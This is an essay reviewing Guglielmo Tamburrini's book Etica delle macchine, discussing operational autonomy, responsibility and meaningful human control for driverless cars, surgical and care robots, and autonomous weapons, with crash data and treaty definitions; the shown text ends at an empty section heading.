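# Guglielmo Tamburrini's book Etica delle macchine on the moral dilemmas of robots and artificial intelligence

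## The book, its author and the idea of a machine that acts alone

*Etica delle macchine* ("Ethics of machines") is a 151-page book in Italian by the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini about machines that make morally weighty choices and carry them out without human help. The Roman publisher Carocci released it at the end of February 2020. In the introduction, Tamburrini asks when people may let such a machine act on its own in tasks that seriously affect someone's physical well-being or fundamental rights, and which responsibilities for controlling it must stay with human beings. *Recensione a "Etica delle macchine"* (Fossa, 2020) quotes both questions in full. Tamburrini spends most of the book working through them for self-driving cars and for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

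According to his profile at Nexa, a research centre in Turin, Tamburrini took a doctorate in philosophy at Columbia University in 1987 and later taught at the University of Naples Federico II, from which he has retired. He worked in an engineering department there and taught a course on minds and machines. He told Oldani (2020), in *Quale etica per le macchine?*, that discussions with his students had mattered a great deal to the book. An earlier book, from 2002, dealt with Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the explanation of intelligent behaviour. From 2005 to 2008 he coordinated ETHICBOTS, the first European project on the ethics of robotics. Its entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, already lists the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems and responsibility for their uses in war among its topics. In 2012 he joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control,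 a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, so he writes about these weapons as a participant in the dispute.

The first two of the six chapters deal with cars, the third with machine autonomy in general, the fourth and fifth with weapons, and the last with work, surveillance and robotic surgery. Fossa concedes that this order may look unusual. A textbook would normally define autonomy before applying it, but Tamburrini has readers grapple with cars for two chapters before he explains the concept.

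### Too fast to correct

In both the cars and the weapons, a robotic body acts on an algorithm's decision so quickly that a person can hardly step in. According to Schiaffonati (2022), in *Guglielmo Tamburrini, Etica delle macchine*, people would need time to recognise that the decision came from an algorithm, understand how the algorithm reached it, and if necessary contest or change it. Many other automated decisions leave that time. A bank's software may turn down a loan in milliseconds, but the applicant can still dispute the refusal the following week, whereas a cyclist in the path of a car has no comparable chance. In Creatori di futuro's *L'etica delle macchine e la necessità del controllo umano*, an interview from the first months of the pandemic, Tamburrini stresses how important it is that European data protection law lets people contest automated decisions.

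Anzalone, in *Guglielmo Tamburrini, Etica delle macchine*, points out that the quick passage from decision to action (p. 11) accounts for much of the machines' effectiveness, but also reduces the chance of a human correction, sometimes to nothing. Slowing a machine down until a person can follow it therefore makes it less effective, and the loss is presumably much greater for a car about to brake than for a drone circling over a target.

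### Operational autonomy

The book's central concept is operational autonomy. Fossa quotes the definition from page 55, under which a machine is operationally autonomous if it can regularly carry out one or more tasks without any human intervention. A car that crosses one junction unaided by luck does not meet this definition. Being autonomous in this sense does not imply that the machine has a mind. In *I sistemi robotici ad autonomia crescente tra etica e diritto*, published the year before the book, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) contrast operational autonomy with personal autonomy, which is what lawyers and moral philosophers usually mean by the word. Only beings that are aware of themselves and their surroundings and can act freely on their own intentions have personal autonomy.

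On page 59 of the book, Tamburrini makes operational autonomy relative to the task a machine performs, the agents whose help it does without, and the surroundings in which it functions regularly. The question of whether a machine is autonomous has no definite answer until all three are specified.

A household thermostat passes easily. Its task is to switch the boiler on and off, it does this independently of the people who live there, and its surroundings are an ordinary heated home. (Mount it above an oven and the third condition fails.)

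These questions are harder to answer for a self-driving car. The Society of Automotive Engineers ranks vehicles on six levels, according to which driving tasks the machine takes over from the driver, and Schiaffonati reports that Tamburrini wants to add to this scale. Keeping the car in its lane while the driver's hands are off the wheel is a different task from driving door to door. The same car may also be autonomous in a reserved lane but not in a city centre, where driving is much harder. A car that needs no driver may still need satellite positioning, sensors in the road and signals from other vehicles. It is then autonomous from human beings but not from other artificial systems, and Tamburrini would rather attribute the autonomy to the whole network than to the single car. After a crash, the company that maintains the road sensors may therefore have to answer questions as well as the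 manufacturer.

Both devices can meet the three conditions, so the conditions alone cannot explain why the car raises moral problems and the thermostat hardly any. Anzalone finds two other differences in the book. First, driving is a task for which a human would carry serious moral responsibility. Second, the most advanced machines learn from experience, adapt when their surroundings change, and pick up skills that nobody explicitly programmed, at times through processes so complex that people cannot fully judge whether an automatic choice was good (p. 110). The book's three conditions leave out abilities such as learning, but in the 2019 article Tamburrini describes autonomy by its what, where and how, and the "how" covers them.

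The boundary between thermostats and the more interesting machines is less clear. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that they have no general criterion, and point instead to tasks requiring perception and judgement that only humans could perform until recently. That boundary keeps shifting, as Schiaffonati says of chess and theorem proving. The moral difference probably does not depend on it, because a car's wrong decision can kill someone whether or not people still think of driving as a human speciality.

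### Duties, consequences and cases

Tamburrini relies mainly on two families of moral theory to judge what people may hand over to such machines. Deontology, the ethics of duties, judges acts by the obligations they respect or break, while consequentialism judges them only by how good or bad their results are. Schiaffonati mentions the example of torture, which a principle of duty forbids but an argument from consequences may allow when it protects the well-being of the community.

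Tamburrini starts from a case rather than from these theories, and lets the theories emerge as people argue about it. In one such case, Oldani reports, a fictional project leader called Valeria and her team at a car manufacturer discuss how their driverless car should behave. Tamburrini told Oldani that ethics, unlike mathematics, has no theorems and proofs to build on, so one examines in depth particular situations that seem exemplary and tries to extract guidance that also applies elsewhere. Schiaffonati acknowledges that this approach does not guarantee that the answers to separate cases will form one coherent set of rules.

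It also leaves room for more than two theories. Schiaffonati lists virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting, among the traditions the book can draw on, and she says that Tamburrini treats the variety as an opportunity. He does so partly because he wants moral argument to end in what he calls an ethical policy (*politica etica*), a moral position turned into rules for individual or collective action. He told Oldani that decision-makers will choose better after hearing all the principles at stake, even if no conclusion can satisfy everybody.

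Anzalone thinks the book simplifies the two main families of ethical theory, especially the ethics of duties, and presents them somewhat schematically as opposed points of reference, though not as the only ones. The other two scholarly reviewers, Fossa and Schiaffonati, don't make this criticism, but they later edited the textbook *Automi e persone* with Tamburrini, so Anzalone's assessment is perhaps more independent.

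Tamburrini has a good answer to the charge that he merely opposes the two. The 2019 article warns against applying the distinction mechanically and declaring one side the winner; a close study of the relevant norms in concrete settings may well end in a compromise. The abstract of Tamburrini's talk *Autonomia delle macchine intelligenti e autonomia dell'uomo* also sets the task of finding a coherent settlement between the two. According to Schiaffonati, the book itself uses a German government commission's guidelines on automated driving as an example of how elements of different theories can work together.

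The charge of simplification is harder to answer, because a compromise between two simplified positions is still simplified. Duties conflict with any calculation of harm if they are absolute prohibitions, but if one duty can outweigh another, and reducing the number of victims is itself a duty, then much of the dispute is within the ethics of duties. Schiaffonati and Tamburrini take this second view in their chapter on weapons in *Automi e persone*, where they write that the obligations concerning responsibility and human dignity have to be balanced against others, such as the obligation to reduce expected casualties. So Tamburrini was at least willing to adopt the more complex view later, and Anzalone's complaint comes down to how much of it a short book for general readers should have included.

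### Moral choices in search of an author

Whichever theory one prefers, Tamburrini holds that its judgements apply to people and not to the machine. On page 64, in a passage that Fossa reproduces, he calls it a category mistake to ascribe praise, blame or moral responsibility to present machines, which have only operational autonomy. A category mistake puts a thing in a kind to which it cannot belong, such as asking what colour the number seven is. Among the people who deserve praise or blame, Tamburrini includes those who provide the political and economic impulse, those who conceive, design, build and distribute the machine, and those who manage and use it.

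Anzalone explains that a machine is not aware of itself or its intentions and does not experience its choices as its own. It may apply moral rules, but it cannot explain why they led to one course of action rather than another. Because it lacks introspection, it has no motives to offer and therefore no genuine moral autonomy. Its moral choices are "in cerca d'autore" (p. 137), in search of an author, as in the title of Pirandello's play, and at least for now that author can only be human.

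The argument assumes that moral autonomy requires both self-awareness and the ability to give reasons. In 2020 there was little need to distinguish these requirements, since the machines in question plainly met neither. By 2025 and 2026 the distinction mattered, because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, routinely gave reasons for their choices. When they answer a moral dilemma, they typically name the relevant principles and rank them. Taken literally, the claim that machines cannot explain why a rule settled a choice is out of date.

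How much this weakens the argument depends on what counts as giving a reason. The stated reason may describe the computation that led to the choice, or it may be plausible text with little connection to it. The closing chapter of *Automi e persone* helps distinguish these cases with a classification that the editors take from the philosopher James Moor. An "explicit" moral agent calculates different courses of action using parameters that represent moral values, functions accordingly, and supplies information that accounts for its computations. Fossa and colleagues cautiously call this an analogue of human justification. They reserve justification in the proper sense for "full" moral agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will. A language model would count as an explicit moral agent if its stated reasons accurately reflected its computations, but not if they were merely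 plausible.

A defender of Tamburrini could give up the point about reasons and rely only on self-awareness, but this is harder to defend than it sounds because there is no agreed test for self-awareness in a machine. A better fallback may be the same chapter's distinction between functioning according to values that others have set and acting on values one has set for oneself. Developers still choose the values they train their models to follow, so the people behind those values are fairly easy to identify, although training can also have effects that nobody intended.

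It is also odd to call something a category mistake only for "present" machines, because a category mistake does not stop being one over time. The number seven, for example, will never have a colour. Tamburrini's claim is really a judgement about what machines currently lack, and people will have to check it again as machines change. His practical point is stronger. Even if some future machine deserved a share of the blame, the engineers, buyers and commanders would not automatically lose theirs, and with a car or a weapon, a reason given after the event comes too late to prevent anything.

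### Meaningful human control

If people are to answer for what a machine does, they need real control over it. This is usually called meaningful human control, which means that a person has enough time, information and authority to change what the machine does. Schiaffonati explains that the word "meaningful" excludes control in name only, as when an operator is formally in charge of a weapon but has too little time or information to intervene sensibly.

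The phrase comes from the debate on weapons. Officials and campaigners had already spoken of "human control", but *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the longer phrase to Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to the British government. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but the Ministry of Defence had stated in a 2011 doctrine note that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors, provided the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 objected that the minister's promise was too vague, because somebody always sets certain parameters of a mission, and in that thin sense even a fully autonomous weapon is under human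 control.

The organisation therefore asked for three things in each attack. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

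Time is not a separate item on this list, although Article 36 adds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration. A year later, UNIDIR suggested more directly that "meaningful" might refer to whether a person has time to intervene, use judgement or call off an attack. It also warned that the word is inherently subjective. Some people would consider a reliable design sufficient control, even if nobody approved each attack. Time can hardly be optional for Tamburrini's purposes, because the lack of it distinguishes the machines he writes about.

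In the conclusions of the 2019 article, Tamburrini gives human control three functions. It protects against malfunctions, makes it possible to identify who is responsible when harm occurs, and ensures that a moral agent takes the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. The third function depends on the category-mistake argument, but the first does not, and it would no longer justify supervision wherever a machine caused less harm working alone. Tamburrini accepts this, writing that human control is not a fetish to defend whatever the consequences, and that an expected fall in road accidents is the sort of benefit that can justify reducing it sharply.

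## Self-driving cars, surgical robots and care robots

In the book's chapters on cars, the fictional project leader Valeria and her team must decide how their driverless car should behave when it cannot avoid a collision and can only affect what it hits. Oldani begins his article with such a case. A mother is taking her child to nursery school in a driverless car when two cyclists, one wearing a helmet and one bareheaded, come round a corner into the junction. The car has no time to brake, and swerving into a wall or the parked cars would endanger the child. The dilemma is which cyclist the car should hit.

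A human driver would hardly have time to choose. In their chapter on cars for *Automi e persone*, written after *Etica delle macchine* came out, Fossa and Tamburrini explain that a computer might, because it reacts faster and does not panic. Valeria's team therefore has to decide, perhaps years ahead, what drivers have so far left to reflex.

### Everyone's safety or the passenger's

The case for treating everyone alike starts from the purpose of self-driving cars. According to Anzalone, introducing them on a large scale is meant to make roads safer by minimising expected harm impartially. A manufacturer that gave its customers priority would accept extra victims and so undermine the justification for introducing the cars. Fossa and Tamburrini add an argument that should appeal even to selfish people. Most passengers are pedestrians at other times, so if every car put its passengers first,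 nearly everyone would run a higher risk overall.

A parent, however, owes her child something she does not owe to strangers, and the ethics of duties can let that obligation outweigh the number of victims. Tamburrini had already described this conflict in *Etica e robotica* (2018), a short article written with the roboticist Bruno Siciliano, in which a car taking its owner's son to school must either run over two pedestrians or crash into a tree. Anzalone reports that in the book Tamburrini asks how many buyers would send their children to school in a car that did not put the children first.

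There is also an argument from consequences for protecting passengers. If buyers refuse impartial cars, the cars will not become widespread and the expected fall in accidents will not happen. Fossa and Tamburrini cite surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in which people imagining themselves as pedestrians or bystanders wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, even by sacrificing a passenger, but said they would not want to travel in such a car.

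The argument from parental duty is weaker than it seems. The pedestrians may also have parents, or children at home, so the same kind of duty is a reason to protect them too, and the manufacturer has no parental duty to anyone. The duty explains why a mother would want such a car, but not why everyone else should allow it on their street. The argument about sales is better, although it weakens if most driverless cars turn out to be taxis, which passengers hire rather than buy.

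Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an "ethical knob" with three settings, which would let the owner of a self-driving car choose whether it favours other people, nobody in particular, or the passenger. Owners would be responsible for the harm their setting caused, though they might plead necessity in court. Fossa and Tamburrini object that most owners would choose to protect themselves and that pedestrians would have no say. They also consider a milder version, in which the car comes with the impartial setting and the owner can change it only after attending a session on the moral implications.

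### A rule that people adapt to

Valeria's dilemma resembles the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Tamburrini points out an important difference on page 26, in a passage Anzalone quotes. The person at the trolley chooses only once, whereas programmers write a rule that every car with that software applies whenever the same conditions recur. Other people can then learn the rule and adapt to it.

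In the helmet case, this reverses the conclusion. If the team wants only to minimise harm in the collision itself, the car should hit the helmeted cyclist, who is more likely to survive. But cyclists who hear of the rule may stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose that in 10 collisions a year a car must hit either a helmeted cyclist, who has a 20% risk of dying, or a bareheaded one, who has a 40% risk. Always hitting the helmeted cyclist causes 2 deaths a year, while choosing at random causes 3, so the rule saves one life. Now suppose that another 1,000 cyclists a year have ordinary crashes, with a 1% risk of death for those wearing helmets and 2% for the others. If 80% wear helmets, 12 of them die (8 with helmets and 4 without). If the rule reduces helmet use to 50%, 15 die, and these three extra deaths outweigh the one life saved.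 On these figures, a fall in helmet use of 10 percentage points would be enough to cancel the benefit.

The argument has a weakness, because by the same figures cyclists are still safer with a helmet. Before anyone changes their habits, 10 of the 800 helmeted cyclists die (1.25%), 8 in ordinary crashes and 2 because of the rule. Of the 200 cyclists without helmets, 4 die (2%). Tamburrini's prediction that cyclists will take their helmets off therefore requires them to overestimate a rare danger or resent the rule. Both are quite possible, but they are guesses about behaviour.

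Another objection, which doesn't depend on such a guess, is that the rule is unfair because it makes careful people bear the risk that careless people have created. The ethics of duties can address this objection directly.

Fossa and Tamburrini relate the reversal to two versions of consequentialism. Act consequentialists judge each choice by its own results, while rule consequentialists ask which system of rules would have the best results if people generally accepted it. Fossa and Tamburrini admit that the longer view only rules out always hitting the helmeted cyclist and leaves Valeria without an answer about what the car should do instead.

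A fixed rule can also remove choices that people value. Tamburrini told Oldani that if every car protected its passengers, a driver who wanted to sacrifice himself to save others could no longer do so. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory because they go beyond what duty requires. Fossa and Tamburrini suggest that a setting of maximum altruism could leave room for them. This would be a strange kind of heroism, though, because the owner would choose it calmly in advance, and the setting would also endanger any passengers who had not agreed to it. The loss of this choice seems a weak objection to driverless cars, since few people would accept more road deaths to preserve opportunities for heroism.

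### What the German commission decided

Tamburrini concludes that a company cannot settle such questions alone. On page 31 he calls for acceptable and "socially shared" ethical policies, which should come from public debate among everyone affected. His main example is the code on automated driving that a German government commission published in 2017. The detailed readings of the code come from texts he co-wrote, not from the book.

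In Guideline 9 of the code, the commission prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when a collision is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another and forbids those who create traffic risks to sacrifice uninvolved people. Within these limits, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Duties therefore come first, and the ethics of consequences applies to the choices they leave open.

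In one of Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples, two cyclists on a tandem skid into the path of a car, which can save them only by swerving into a pedestrian at the roadside. Counting victims favours the swerve. The code forbids it, because the pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger. Fossa and Tamburrini infer that passengers, by contrast, are always involved in creating the risk, so their protection cannot be an unconditional priority. (This is hard on a small child who never chose the trip.)

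The helmet case fits the code less well. A helmet is equipment, not a personal feature like those on the commission's list, so the guideline does not clearly forbid cars from taking it into account. Fossa and Tamburrini do note, however, that the commission never claimed its list was complete. It is also unclear how programmers can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another. One answer is that they may lower everyone's risk in advance but may not sacrifice one identifiable person to save two others. Fossa and Tamburrini omit the ban on offsetting from their summary, which makes the guideline seem to allow more harm reduction than it does.

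### Do driverless cars reduce harm?

All of this assumes that driverless cars will hurt fewer people, which was largely a forecast when the book appeared. Teoh and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include many trivial bumps, so the researchers had to judge which crashes people would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they kept only 22% of 736 crashes. They could calculate crash rates only for the robotaxi company Waymo, because no other operator had usable mileage data.

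Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. People driving in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, at 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, according to the IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

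Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles in Austin, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers at the four-city average would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the Austin result. The study also left out motorways, where Waymo did not operate at the time. In Tamburrini's terms, the study supports the cars' autonomy only for one task in particular surroundings.

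Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gives two reasons for caution about such figures. Operators write the crash descriptions themselves and often omit important facts. When Jang had a language model sort crashes by these descriptions, it classed 46% of the crashes with a named police force as not reportable because the descriptions never mentioned the police. If the IIHS team relied on the same descriptions, it may have missed some crashes. Even if it missed as many Waymo crashes as it counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

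The other reason is that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure. Jang calculates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injure someone.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of fatal crashes at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have fewer than one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the IIHS comparison can show almost nothing about deaths. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less and injure fewer people is strong, but the claim that they save lives still rests partly on inference.

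The typical crash is also quite unlike Valeria's dilemma. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human drivers, and a stationary car cannot choose whom to hit. Rules for unavoidable collisions are still necessary, but they probably affect far fewer people than the car's ordinary caution does.

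Safer cars could also lead people to travel more. Tamburrini told Oldani that passengers who can read or work on the way may give up public transport, so emissions could rise even if each kilometre pollutes less. Fossa and Tamburrini add that people may move further from their work. At the IIHS rates, people would have to travel more than three times as far before crashes returned to their old number. But if each kilometre caused a fifth less pollution, only a quarter more driving would cancel the reduction in emissions.

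*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or damage across all American driverless fleets fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Mileage roughly tripled, however, so the number of incidents nearly doubled, which is why the total matters as well as the rate. Whether the increase is a net harm depends on how many of those miles replaced human driving.

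### Surgical robots and the surgeon's control

The book's last chapter covers surgical robots. In surgery a human expert is already present, so the question is what that person must still be able to do. Tamburrini had worked out the argument in more detail with engineers and a surgeon in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019). They start from an existing scale of six levels of autonomy and ask what meaningful human control requires at each of the first four.

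| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements, scaling them down and filtering out tremor | Direct the whole operation |
| 1 | Guides the instruments or keeps them out of certain areas | Overrule the robot's corrections, with enough time and information to judge them |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon selects | Watch without touching the controls, and take over promptly |
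| 3 | Proposes a strategy for a task | Understand the options, compare them and approve one in time |
| 4 | Performs a whole operation under supervision | Left aside as speculative |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation without supervision | Left aside as speculative |

Two robots at the same level may need very different supervision. ROBODOC, which surgeons have long used in hip replacements, mills bone. Bone is rigid, so the robot can measure it precisely and little changes during the work. STAR, an experimental robot, sews together the cut ends of an intestine, which moves as the patient breathes and blood flows. Both robots carry out a task under supervision, but STAR's supervisor must check more often and also judge how well the robot adapts. In tests on pig tissue and on a live, anaesthetised pig, STAR did better than expert surgeons on several measures of the quality of the join.

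Ficuciello and colleagues also point out a problem in microsurgery, where few surgeons are skilled enough to join tiny blood vessels. A robot could let less experienced surgeons offer the operation to many more patients. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, those surgeons cannot supervise it properly. Training might solve this, though the article leaves the question open.

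Machine learning adds another difficulty at level 3. Surgeons can approve a strategy sensibly only if they understand the reasons for it, and what a robot has learned can be hard to interpret. Tamburrini and his co-authors suggest that such robots may need modules that explain the strategies they propose. When they wrote, robots learned from human surgeons' strategies. The problem could get worse if robots later learn from other robots' strategies and the results for patients.

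When something goes wrong, Ficuciello and colleagues look first at whether the surgeon carried out these duties of control. A surgeon may be responsible if she neglected them and could have prevented the harm by fulfilling them. If she fulfilled them, she can rebut the accusation, and responsibility may pass to others, such as the manufacturer. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest writing the duties into clinical guidelines, because under Italian criminal law a doctor who follows suitable guidelines may escape punishment for harm caused by lack of skill.

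This works well when somebody was negligent. It is less helpful when the surgeon supervised the robot properly, the engineers tested it properly and it still injured the patient. Fossa and Tamburrini concede, in discussing cars, that without negligence nobody involved seems fully responsible, and that dividing responsibility among many people can be very hard in practice. The law can still make a manufacturer or an insurer compensate the patient, but this does not identify anyone who deserves blame.

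### A better surgeon that nobody understands

Schiaffonati suggests also discussing a harder case than the book's examples, in which a system performs better than people but nobody can explain how it works, so informed control is impossible. Suppose a surgical robot's patients suffer half as many complications as those of good surgeons, but no surgeon can say why it cuts where it does. Requiring a surgeon to understand and approve each strategy would mean deliberately using a worse method.

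Tamburrini accepts limits to human control. In the 2019 article, he and his colleagues consider a ruptured aneurysm, where a robot might stop the bleeding faster than any surgeon could approve its plan. They propose a new level between 3 and 4, at which the robot would plan and carry out a few narrow tasks without anyone's permission. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (2024), Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini again point to tensions between preserving human control and doing what is best for the patient.

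The emergency exception depends on a lack of time, however, and Schiaffonati's robot raises a problem even when there is plenty. A better reply is that a surgeon can notice a failure without being able to explain the robot's plan, and may, for example, see unexpected bleeding and stop the machine. Doctors also use treatments that they do not fully understand when good trials show that they work. STAR's success with pigs is not enough evidence for this purpose. Doctors need results from human patients, including unusual ones, because average results can look good despite rare and serious failures.

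Patients can also decide for themselves, unlike the cyclist at Valeria's junction, which is an important difference between the surgical robot and the car. Ficuciello and colleagues want patients to know how the robot's results compare with a surgeon's and what power the surgeon has to intervene. A patient who understands this may reasonably choose the opaque robot.

### A robot and a refused medicine

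Care robots raise the question of consent in the home. Neither Anzalone nor Schiaffonati reports a chapter on them in the book, and Amoroso and Tamburrini set them aside in a footnote, but Siciliano and Tamburrini discuss them briefly in the 2018 article. A robot assistant can help an elderly person keep living independently. If that person refuses to take a medicine, may the robot order them to take it? Siciliano and Tamburrini ask how to balance protecting health against protecting personal freedom, but do not give an answer.

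Tamburrini's later work with Fossa suggests part of an answer. They define moral paternalism, roughly, as deciding what is best for people against their will when they have every right to decide for themselves. To them, the charge of paternalism does not seem entirely appropriate for collision rules, which protect the welfare of everyone on the road. When someone refuses a medicine, the harm usually falls on that person, so the charge is much stronger. A robot that reminds its user or explains what the medicine is for respects the refusal in a way that a robot giving orders does not.

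There is also usually time for a person to step in. If someone refuses a pill at breakfast, the robot can tell a doctor or a relative, who can talk to them that morning. This may be why the case does not appear in a book about decisions too fast to correct. But if the robot reports every refusal, the user, like the cyclists, may adapt to the rule and start hiding the pills.

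## Autonomous weapons: the case for a ban and the case against

In the fourth and fifth chapters, Tamburrini discusses autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A patient can choose an opaque surgical robot, but people targeted by these weapons do not consent, and contesting a killing afterwards cannot undo it.

A person decides whether a remotely piloted drone fires, so it is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, even if it avoids obstacles, holds its course and processes sensor data by itself. In *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome*, a chapter published two years before the book, Tamburrini (2018) explains why armed forces might want to remove that person. Control signals may have to travel thousands of kilometres, and the delay can exceed a second, so a remote pilot has little chance in a dogfight against a competent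 pilot in a cockpit. Water disrupts the signals to unmanned submarines. In Ukraine, jamming has since become a more pressing reason.

### One gun, two modes

Tamburrini's main example in the 2018 chapter is the SGR-A1, a fixed robotic gun that Samsung developed for South Korea's border with the North. It can detect an intruder more than a kilometre away. In supervised mode it aims, and an operator decides whether to shoot. In unsupervised mode it can fire without an operator's decision. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon covers only the unsupervised mode, so whether the gun counts as one depends on how it is set.

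The gun also depends heavily on its surroundings. Nobody may enter the demilitarised zone, so the gun mainly has to tell people from animals and moving branches. It cannot reliably recognise a wounded soldier, or one surrendering in an unusual posture, and Tamburrini doubts that it could tell a defector running south from an attacker. He therefore criticises the American definition for not including the environment in which a weapon can regularly do its task.

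This criticism is useful to a commander deciding where to put the gun, but it would make a poor treaty clause. If a weapon counts as autonomous only where it works properly, a ban would not cover the most dangerous case, an unsupervised gun that shoots the wrong people in a crowded village. The American wording avoids this problem.

In chapter 5, Tamburrini warns that the choice of definition can decide the debate in advance. If the definition covers every weapon able to steer itself after launch, it includes homing missiles that armies have used for decades, and most governments would reject a ban at once. If it is very narrow, there is nothing to ban. The British doctrine note of 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, which no weapon could do at the time. China told the UN talks in 2018 that it meant weapons that nobody can stop once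 they have started, which a government can agree to ban without giving up anything it wants.

The United Nations' expert group on these weapons, the GGE on LAWS, looked for a definition in between. Its *Rolling text* (2025), from December, provisionally described them as combinations of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Much may depend on the "and", which requires all three functions. Some drones in Ukraine keep homing in on a tank after jamming has cut the link to the pilot who marked it. A person identified and selected that tank, so the drone is arguably not autonomous. But if it loses sight of the tank and locks on to another vehicle nearby, the drone has selected the target itself.

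### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

One argument from duty is that machines cannot meet the obligations that the law of war places on anyone who attacks. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out three that matter here:

- **Distinction** limits attacks to military objectives. It protects civilians, and a related rule protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- **Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
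- **Precaution** requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Some of the evidence in the 2018 chapter on distinction is out of date. Tamburrini cites the roboticist Lora Weiss, who wrote in 2011 that a drone at midday could not tell a dry bush from a sleeping dog. Image recognition has improved greatly since then. It is still much harder to judge what people are about to do, for example when a man with a rifle could be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. Enemies can also exploit the cues the machine relies on, for instance by pretending to surrender, much as the cyclists in Tamburrini's example adapt to a rule about helmets.

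Tamburrini also stresses how hard it is to test such a weapon. To be 95% confident that it attacks a protected person in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, an army would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, in conditions that resemble the real battlefield. Once the enemy changes tactics, those trials may no longer be representative, and commanders would have to judge whether the results still apply. Tamburrini considers this difficulty sufficient by itself to justify a moratorium.

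Better sensors may help a machine predict that a strike will kill four civilians, but they cannot measure whether the strike is proportionate, meaning whether four deaths are excessive for destroying one radar station. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would decide, but reasonable commanders disagree. Programmers could write in a limit, but they would then be making the moral judgement months before the strike, without knowing the circumstances.

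Machines could perhaps do best at precaution. A missile that recognises a school bus could turn away faster than any operator could react. But it could respond only to changes it can recognise, and a person watching the same scene on a screen might notice something that nobody had thought to make it recognise.

### Responsibility and dignity

Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a wedding convoy for a military column. The commander ordered a lawful mission, the engineers tested the weapon carefully, and nobody could have foreseen the error. Criminal courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowingly took the risk. Tamburrini regards blaming the machine as a category mistake, so there may be nobody to punish.

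States could respond by holding whoever activates the weapon responsible for everything it does. That would formally close the responsibility gap and probably make commanders more cautious, but it would also punish some of them for events they could neither foresee nor prevent.

The argument from dignity concerns the victims. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a human being should decide whether to kill another. A person can recognise the target as a fellow human being and choose not to shoot even when the law permits it, whereas a machine only checks whether the data fit a category.

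Critics answer that victims of war have seldom received much recognition of their humanity. A gunner firing at coordinates ten kilometres away does not consider it, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects it. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves recalled that he had a German soldier in his sights but could not bring himself to shoot because the man was taking a bath. He handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Human discretion gave the bather a chance of survival, though a poor one, that a machine following the law would not have given him.

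A technically perfect weapon, one that never struck a protected person and always stopped in time, would answer the objections based on distinction and precaution. It would also mostly solve the problem of responsibility, because an unlawful attack could happen only if somebody ordered it, and that person would be to blame. The objection based on proportionality would partly remain, because engineers cannot perfect a judgement whose correct answer is disputed.

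The argument from dignity is the only one of these that does not depend on how well the weapon performs, so it would have to justify a ban even if the ban meant more civilian deaths. If duties have to be balanced against one another, as Schiaffonati and Tamburrini later accepted, dignity alone could not settle whether to ban these weapons.

### Fewer dead civilians

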